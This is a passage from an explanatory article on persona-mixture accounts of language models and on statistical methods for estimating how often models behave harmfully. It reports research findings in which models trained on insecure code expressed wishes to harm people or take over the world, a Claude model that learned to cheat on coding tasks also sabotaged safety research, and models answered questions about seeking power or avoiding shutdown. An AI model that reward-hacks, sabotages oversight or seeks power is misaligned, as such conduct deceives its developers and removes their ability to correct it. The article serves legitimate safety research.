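The response distribution changes in this example because the weights on the two personas change, while each persona's habits stay the same. The log-odds start at −3.89, and each sentence adds ln 3, or 1.10. The weight itself rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

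The arithmetic assumes that each sentence is independent of the others, given the persona. If the second sentence repeats the first, both personas would probably write it, so the odds should hardly change. Text the model generated counts as evidence in the same way as text from the user. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning, in which wrong answers in the context led to more wrong answers. One way to describe this is that a history of errors is more likely under a persona that makes errors, so it shifts the odds towards that persona.

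In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved that any behaviour that starts with a positive weight in such a mixture, however small, can come to dominate in some context. The proof relies on assumptions about how distinguishable the components are.

### From hidden topics to simulated characters

The latent variable in this kind of model can also be a task instead of a character, as in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). The paper's example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although the prompt doesn't state that the task is to name nationalities. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from examples in its context, without any change to its network.

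Xie and colleagues assume that each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual form of a short biography. To predict a document's later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. The same calculation works on a list of examples. It weights each concept's prediction by that concept's probability given the prompt. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is its starting value multiplied by exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio of the wrong concept to the right one per example. If r is −0.1, that factor is 0.007 after 50 examples.

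Prompts don't look like training documents. A prompt might give Einstein's nationality and then Gandhi's, but a biography wouldn't. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still infers the right concept if each example provides more information about it than is lost through the unnatural joins between examples. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that a simple type of random process generates the documents. In experiments on such artificial text, larger networks learned better from the examples in a prompt than smaller ones with the same training loss. The theory can't explain this difference because it describes the training distribution, not the network.

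In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treated the author of a text as the latent variable. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of statements, type B another, and type O everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them. Of the articles the network produced, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an O author.

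A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A articles, the network produced A statements 89% of the time. He concludes that it makes sense to ask what an article's author believes, but not what such a network as a whole believes, because its articles contradict one another. He adds that real models are less consistent. For example, one version of GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, and then that her mother always used to make it.

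Also in 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators", which separates the system that produces text from the characters in the text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) built on the essay in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, where they call the model together with its sampling loop a simulator and the characters simulacra. They say that, unlike an actor who studies one role in advance, a simulator has a distribution over all characters that fit the text so far, and that each new piece of text narrows this distribution.

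Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then questions it. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Someone who had chosen an object at the start couldn't do this. A chatbot could commit to one object by first writing its choice in a hidden note, because the note would be part of the context. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot isn't committed to a single character either. In their view, it has no true self for users to uncover when they coax it into making threats, only "role-play all the way down". Their argument is mainly about base models.

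*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to simulating people, for example to test a chatbot on artificial users. If a researcher describes a person by age, job and home town and runs a base model twice, the two runs may describe people with incompatible opinions. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error, since many different people fit the description and each run picks out a different group of them. To keep the same person, a researcher has to add the new details from a run to the context, because nothing else preserves them.

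In tests on five collections of dialogues, seven base models gave real people's next remarks about the same probability per token as their own samples, as expected if both came from one distribution. The instruction-tuned versions of these models gave their own remarks much higher probabilities than the human ones. This shows that the base models match human dialogue better overall, but not that their distribution has parts that correspond to individual people.

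### The persona selection model

Kang and colleagues argue that post-training moves a model away from a mixture of people and gives it a single voice that depends little on the context. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, see more continuity. They make two claims:

1. In its first phase of training, a model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
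2. Post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character.

*The persona selection model* gives a formal account similar to the careless-persona example. The first phase of training produces a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each post-training example pairs an input x with a desired output y and counts as evidence, raising the weight of Assistants that would answer x with y and lowering the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the Assistant can vary from run to run, and the context of a conversation can shift the distribution further.

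Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain a strange result from 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in reply to programming requests. The models then also generated text expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. In a later experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, including with the claim that the United States had 38 states.

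The formula for the best post-training distribution, p*, doesn't predict this spread because it treats each prompt separately. If only programming requests carry a reward, p* is identical to the reference model on all other prompts. The persona selection model adds a latent variable that all prompts share. Suppose a malicious Assistant has a weight of 1% and writes insecure code in half of its programs, while a helpful one does so in 1% of its programs. One insecure program raises the malicious version's weight to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. That weight then affects replies to all other prompts. Real training changes a network in much smaller steps, but it shifts the weight in the same direction.

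The explanation also accounts for why the same programs no longer make the model broadly malicious if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. Both versions of the Assistant would comply with such a request, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the weights on the personas barely change. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the post, describes a case from the company's own training. A Claude model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Asking the model to cheat during training prevented both behaviours.

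These results fit a shared persona better than a general leak from one task to another. The archaic bird names led to answers from a particular century, whereas a leak might have produced bad answers of any kind. The underlying idea is older, but the post appeared after the experiments, so it explains results that were already known.

Marks and colleagues also accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax Claude uses to call tools, which no persona in the original training text knows. They describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. In the mixture formula, this changes a component, p(y | x, k), rather than a mixture weight. If training can change both, far fewer outcomes would contradict the mixture account.

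### Evidence from inside the network

Some of the evidence is behaviour with no obvious source in post-training. Claude models have written "our ancestors" when discussing why humans crave sugar, and one running a small shop told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with making paperclips, a stock example in discussions of dangerous AI. They think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded that goal.

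Researchers can also use the network's activations to distinguish between explanations that predict the same text. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. According to Marks and colleagues, features found in a base model usually work in its post-trained version too. They cite a 2025 study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature that became more active after training on bad examples. The same feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the model misbehave more often, and turning it down reduced the misbehaviour.

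*The Assistant Axis* reports that several models have a direction in their activations that tracks how fully each model is in its usual Assistant mode. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to identify as something else, and movement along this direction predicted when they would start behaving in harmful or bizarre ways. Marks and colleagues add that the same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters.

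These findings suggest that post-training reuses material from the first phase of training, though they may exaggerate how much. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current methods will mostly find reused features if those are easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. Some features exist only after post-training (under 1% in one study), and they often relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions.

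### What the Assistant may leave out

Some behaviour doesn't look like that of any plausible character. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its written reasoning, denied it in its answer, then apologised and confirmed it again. Certain strings of nearly meaningless text can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, though it is hard to see why they would persuade a person.

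Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to a simulator that tries to portray the Assistant but does it badly. They compare this to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong or may not know the right temperature, but either way the line is an attempt to write the character. The line would count against their account only if it served some other purpose, such as passing on a coded message. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to test from behaviour alone, because human-like behaviour counts as support and most other behaviour counts as a poor portrayal.

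One experiment measured next-token probabilities after a prompt written as part of the user's turn. The prompt describes a coin flip that will decide between two tasks and stops just before the result. One task is a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and the other is a request for help with mass poisoning. When heads was assigned to the dice problem, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It favoured the side assigned to the preferred task across 50 variants, including ones that swapped heads and tails, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

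The Assistant's preferences don't affect a coin flip, so a pure predictor of text should have stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues take the departure from 50% as evidence against the most extreme version of their view, in which a post-trained model is still only a predictor. They suggest that the network itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, that the Assistant's traits may influence all the text the network generates, or that the model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

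These explanations are part of a wider disagreement about where goal-directed behaviour comes from. One extreme view is that the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and could stop. The opposite view is that the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. An intermediate view is that post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. For example, a system trained to keep users talking could switch to a new persona whenever a user seemed bored, even if no persona aimed to keep users talking.

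Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant persona to explain most of a model's behaviour. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities the model already has, and reusing a persona is an easy way for a network to fit examples of helpful conversation. The first reason may weaken as developers do more post-training. The researchers had the impression that the persona account did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure how complete the account is and whether it will continue to hold.

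### Does the model have the character's mind?

When a chatbot writes that it is frustrated by a program that won't run, the mixture assigns a probability to the sentence but doesn't determine what, if anything, is frustrated. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three positions. Realists hold that the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that it generates a fictional character, as a novelist does.

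The paper defends fictionalism, arguing that realism can't explain how such mental states would arise from training. It also argues that simulation, taken literally, raises difficult conceptual questions, and that fictionalism avoids them while accounting for the same data. On this view, a researcher who finds a feature for deception should ask whether it belongs to the model or to a character that the model is writing.

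Marks and colleagues use the language of both simulation and fiction. They are willing to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to Hamlet, but are more cautious about doing so for the network. Shanahan and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether a network represents its characters explicitly. All three readings fit any set of response probabilities, so we can't decide between them by counting outputs.

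### One distribution, many mixtures

Fitting a mixture of personas to a model's outputs doesn't show that the model contains those personas, because any response distribution can be written as a mixture. For each possible response, we can define a persona that always gives that response and weight it by the response's probability. This mixture matches the distribution exactly but adds no information beyond the distribution itself.

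Marks and colleagues describe a less trivial case. Suppose a model has learned about events up to 2025, and developers train it to say it doesn't know what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might express a persona called Alice, who knows the results and lies. Or it might express an honest Alice on most subjects and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's knowledge ends in 2020, so he isn't lying when he says he doesn't know. The replies could be identical in both cases.

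More data can sometimes help us choose between descriptions. Suppose a model answers yes to a question about its tastes half the time. It could have one persona that answers at random, or two personas, one that always says yes and one that always says no. Sampling each answer in a new conversation won't tell these apart, because both descriptions predict independent 50/50 answers. Asking for several choices within one conversation can distinguish them, as long as each persona makes its choices independently.

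| Mixture | Yes on the first choice | Two separate conversations agree | Two choices in one conversation agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persona that says yes half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two equally likely personas, one always yes, one always no | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Two equally likely personas, saying yes 80% and 20% of the time | 50% | 50% | 68% |

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that single predictions can't identify the distribution of a latent variable, but sequences of outputs can if the model treats the items in a sequence as interchangeable.

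Even then, the latent variable may exist only in the description. A Pólya urn, for example, starts with one yes ball and one no ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same kind, and repeats. Two draws in a row agree two thirds of the time. The urn gives every sequence of answers the same probability as a mixture of personas with fixed tendencies to say yes, spread evenly from 0% to 100%. But the urn has no fixed tendency; each draw just makes the same answer more likely next time. A language model that copies its earlier answers could produce the same statistics, so agreement within a conversation doesn't prove that a persona was there from the start.

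### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

A mixture becomes a testable claim once it specifies how the weights should change. For example, if the careless persona has a weight of 2% and makes each sentence sloppy with probability 0.3, against 0.1 for the careful one, the first sentence is sloppy with probability 0.104. The probability for the second sentence rises to 0.112 if the first is sloppy and falls to 0.103 if it isn't. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is still 0.104. A model's own samples contain no new information about the world, so they shouldn't change its predictions on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

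Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported their results and a researcher asks a language model to fill in the other 50. The order of the patients is irrelevant, so the prediction for a patient should be the same on average whether the model fills in that patient first or last. Exact Bayesian prediction always has this property when the order of the data doesn't matter. A model that lacks the property therefore isn't making exact Bayesian predictions, but having it doesn't prove that a model is.

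Falck and colleagues gave models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 sequences of random numbers, or short records of symptoms and diagnoses, and had the models continue them many times. When the models saw 50 zeros and ones and added 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often did not. Violations became more frequent when the models added 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both models tested on the symptom records also deviated. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

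This result counts against a narrow version of the persona formula, in which a fixed latent variable generates each example independently. The multiplication by 3 for every sentence assumes that version. The result doesn't count against the general formula, because that formula can express any distribution. The tests used artificial data and models that are now old.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly within one context and read the probability of each option from its logits. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of answers with five the model had given in separate runs removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that a list of earlier answers gives the model information about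 how divided it is between the options. They note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

Another test is the order of examples, which an exact Bayesian predictor would ignore when it carries no information. Language models don't ignore it. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction and measure how much accuracy is lost. After 256 random zeros and ones, the slightly smoothed predictions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a log loss 0.020 bits per symbol higher than those of a Bayesian predictor. This difference is small compared with the 1 bit of log loss from predicting a fair coin toss. With few examples, the model was also much closer to the Bayesian predictor than to one that repeats the observed frequencies. The researchers prove that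 if a model's predictions are this close to Bayesian on average, they can't also vary greatly with the order. Their main tests, like Falck's, used simple statistical data, so they provide little evidence about characters.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did test personas. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, in its post-trained version, whether it would say statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", after up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona. The five main personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers read the probability of a matching answer from the logits for "Yes" and "No". They also steered the model by adding a multiple m of a fixed vector to its activations. Their equation for the persona's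 log-odds after N examples is

ln(odds) = b + γ × N^(1 − α) + a × m

where b is the starting log-odds and γ, α and a are constants fitted to the data. Examples add evidence and steering shifts the starting point. The probabilities followed the S-shaped curve that this implies, and the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured values. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become likelier than not.

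In the simple calculation, every example is independent evidence, so α is 0 and each example adds the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues included the exponent 1 − α because earlier studies had found that later examples count for less. If α were 0.5, the careless persona would need 13 sentences instead of 4 to pass a weight of 50%. The mixture still describes the shift well, but it discounts later examples, which Bayes' rule doesn't do when examples are independent.

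The equation compares one persona with its absence and describes averages over many questions. Some other models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. The good fit also doesn't show that a persona learned from examples would behave consistently on other kinds of questions. Without that consistency, the persona selection model can't explain why training on insecure code affects conversations about world domination.

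## What can repeated sampling show about how a model tends to behave?

A persona's weight may help explain why a model gives harmful advice, but a developer about to release the model also needs to know how often it will do so. The usual method is to run the model many times and count the harmful responses. The count is used to estimate a propensity, which is the probability that a model behaves in a given way over a stated set of contexts.

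### A rate over contexts and responses

Let B(x, y) be 1 if response y to context x shows the behaviour, and 0 if it doesn't. The propensity is

Σₓ d(x) Σ_y p(y | x) B(x, y)

where d(x) is the share of context x in the set and p(y | x) is the response distribution. The inner sum is the probability of the behaviour in one context, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the elicitation probability. The outer sum averages it over contexts. A different mix of contexts gives a different propensity for the same model, as when the rate of harmful advice fell from 1 in 200 to 1 in 9,000.

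Sampler settings also affect how often a model gives a particular answer. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's probability of the right answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At temperature 1, the model gets 2/3 of the answers right on average. At temperature 0, it is right whenever that probability is above 1/2, which is true for 3/4 of the questions. A claim that a model lies 2% of the time is therefore incomplete without the contexts and sampler settings.

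### Too few samples or too few prompts

An estimated propensity can be wrong because the researcher drew too few responses to each prompt, or because the prompts happened to be unusual. Miller separates the two. With n independent prompts and K responses to each,

standard error = √((V + W/K) / n)

V is the variance of the behaviour's probability between prompts. W is the average over prompts of p(1 − p), the variance of a single outcome on a prompt where the behaviour has probability p. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

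If the probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6:

| Prompts | Responses to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | unlimited | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

Drawing one response to each of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.6 points, half the 3.2 points from drawing ten responses to each of 100 prompts. A researcher who used the 100 prompts but treated all 1,000 responses as independent would wrongly report 1.6 points. Prompts can also be related to one another. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and accounting for this raised the standard error in one of Miller's examples from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

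If the answer is a single token, the researcher can read its probability from the network instead of sampling, which removes W. Setting the temperature to 0 also removes the variation within a prompt, but Miller advises against it. On a true-or-false test with evenly spread probabilities, it would triple V, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the quantity being measured, as the earlier example showed.

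### Right once and right every time

An average over single tries can hide how reliable a model is on each question. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, it gets M independent tries right with probability pᴹ. Suppose a model's single-try score is 97%. If p is 0.97 for every question, the model gets all five of five tries right on 86% of questions. If it always answers 97% of questions correctly and always misses the rest, it gets all five right on 97% of questions. Asking each question several times can distinguish these two cases, even though their single-try scores are the same.

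Requiring repeated success also filters out lucky guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) analyses this use with the same kind of formula. Someone guessing among four options has a one in four chance of being right once, but only about a one in a thousand chance of being right five times in a row. A short run of successes is still weak evidence that a model will almost always succeed. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a model consistent if it is equivalent to a guesser who is right 99% of the time. Ten correct answers out of ten can't establish that, because a model that is right 75% of the time would also get all ten right about 6% of the time.

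### No occurrences in a thousand samples

The same arithmetic applies to behaviour that never appears in a test. If its true rate is r, the probability of not seeing it in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this is about 5% when r is 0.003, or about 3/n. A test of 1,000 samples with no occurrences therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate, with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the behaviour would appear at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

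At a rate of 0.3%, a billion uses would produce three million occurrences. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion samples without an occurrence.

The bound also assumes a new prompt for each sample. Suppose 1% of prompts always trigger the behaviour and the rest never do. A test with one response to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find the behaviour, but a test with 100 responses to each of ten prompts would miss it about 90% of the time.

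### Estimating what sampling misses

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens by making it more common and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a fixed prompt. The researchers alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses more often. They sample from this version and weight each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if half the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.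 But the estimate will probably miss any kind of harmful response that the original model can give and the unsafe version hardly ever produces.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare prompts instead of rare responses. They used greedy decoding, so each prompt had one possible next token, and asked how often a random prompt would produce a given target token. They generated prompts by picking each token independently, following eight recipes such as random English words or fragments of Python code. For each recipe, they ran transformers with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

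Two of their methods used importance sampling, and both looked for prompts likely to produce the target by using gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect the target's logit. One method treated the positions in the prompt as independent. The other changed one token at a time and could find tokens that worked only in combination. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

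The two other methods extrapolated from ordinary samples, so they didn't need a prompt that triggered the target. The better one split each sample's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them across samples, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did worse than importance sampling, but Wu and Hilton think such methods are worth pursuing because a triggering input can be impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

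The ranking of the methods depended partly on how the researchers scored them. Several methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which the error measure couldn't handle, so the researchers first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't know those probabilities. They repeated the tests without the adjustment, using an error measure that accepts zeros. The importance sampling methods frequently returned zero for the rarest targets, while the recombination method overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

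Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. It starts with many activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes altered copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the vectors pass each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. When over- and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did better than the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. An estimate that tends to be too high may be the better choice for a developer who mainly fears missing a catastrophe.

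All these results on rare prompts come from tiny models and single tokens. Wu and Hilton point out that developers could filter out a single dangerous token, whereas the behaviour they worry about usually involves long responses or a series of actions.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues worked with full-size models and asked how the worst case grows with the number of prompts. A prompt that didn't produce a harmful response may still have had a 1% chance of doing so, and this hidden probability provides more information than a yes or no. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each receives one response, the probability of at least one harmful response is

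1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, this comes to 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

Their forecast uses the highest probabilities in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for many distributions −ln(−ln Q(n)) rises in a straight line with ln n once n is large. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 2/3:

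| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | forecast |

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they used the chain rule to compute the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which required no sampling. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecast of the worst prompt was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the extremes.

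A fixed sentence is only one of many possible harmful responses, so the team also sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under up to 100,000 different system prompts. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, which are those where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above one half.

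A line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas a popular model handles billions. Most importantly, the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use.

### From choices to preferences

Researchers also use repeated sampling to infer what a model prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers typically asked each question ten times, presented the options in both orders, and fitted the formula

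P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, which measures how much the model favours it, and σ² is the variance of that utility. Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. That probability is 0.5 when the averages are equal and 0.84 when their difference equals the denominator.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models better. Their choices also formed fewer cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three options formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

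Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question format had produced the ranking of countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and found a similar kind of ranking. When they added a neutral midpoint, the model chose it every time. They averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so this doesn't directly retest the ten-to-one figure. But it shows that the model doesn't express the preference when it can give a neutral answer.

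The forced choices may still be informative. Mazeika and colleagues found that when a model is indifferent between two options, it often picks the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, so a preference for one letter can't explain the ranking of countries. The ranking may describe how the model breaks ties when it is forced to choose. That is a real propensity, but a much narrower one than valuing some lives at a tenth of others.

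The two teams' results also differ on how much wording matters. When Mazeika and colleagues changed the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version remained highly correlated. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. One possible reason for the difference between the two results is that the list used by Mazeika and colleagues, which includes both an asteroid strike and a kayak, has many easy comparisons, and these keep the overall ranking stable even if the close ones change.

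*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ranking could explain a model's choices. If every item has a fixed score and the same kind of random noise, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven models violated this condition far more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers held wording and order fixed. In a dilemma about whom a driverless car should sacrifice, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

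The formula that Mazeika's team used allows some of these violations because it gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A has an average utility of 1 and a variance of 4, while B and C have averages of 0.5 and 0 and variances of 0.05. The formula then gives a probability of 0.60 for A over B and 0.94 for B over C, but only 0.69 for A over C. But it cannot produce a true cycle like the one in the driverless car dilemma, because it always gives the option with the higher average a probability above 0.5.

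A mixture of rankings can produce cycles, just as votes can. Suppose a model follows the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted such mixtures and found that they often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. They interpret the rankings as coherent perspectives within one model. But describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about which US city has more people took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, even though these questions have a single correct order. Extra rankings can therefore reflect mistakes as well as competing values.

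A related problem arises when a model judges what someone else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for different items. If the answers are consistent, the difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

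Even a ranking that predicts choices well may not predict other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes and predicted 94% of held-out choices correctly. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their work was judged the best. Judges who didn't know the outcome on offer preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could adjust their effort, since work written after a direct appeal to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. The utilities therefore describe how the models tend to choose between listed outcomes, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the same outcomes work as incentives.

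### Comparing models on fixed responses

Researchers can compare models without sampling, because the chain rule gives the probability of any response, including one the model didn't write. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) computes the log-probability of each response in a fixed collection of N prompt-response pairs under hundreds of models. To compare two models, the researchers subtract one model's list of log-probabilities from the other's, then subtract the average difference from every entry. The sum of the squared results, divided by 2N, approximates the KL divergence between the models' response distributions.

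Suppose three responses have log-probabilities of −10, −20 and −30 under one model and −11, −19 and −33 under another. The differences are 1, −1 and 3, and their average is 1. Subtracting the average from each difference leaves 0, −2 and 2. The squares of these add up to 8, so the estimated divergence is 8/6, or 1.33. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution that the collection came from, which may not be true of a chatbot with its own style.

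In a plot of 552 models based on these distances, models from the same family were near one another. The log-probabilities also showed the effect of training data. After a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on a collection called Tulu 3, the average log-probability it gave that collection's responses rose from −246 to −138, while the average for a different collection fell from −86 to −121.

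This comparison has no sampling noise and doesn't need anyone to judge the responses, but it covers only the responses in the collection. If none of them contains a particular harmful behaviour, two models could be close together on the map and still differ a thousandfold in how often they do it.

Oyama and colleagues also measured how a model's position changes with the prompt. Repeating the prompt moved models in a consistent direction, as did adding "Let's think step by step". Making both changes moved them by roughly the sum of the two shifts. Changing the context can therefore systematically alter a model's response distribution, even when the request stays the same.

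### From the test to use

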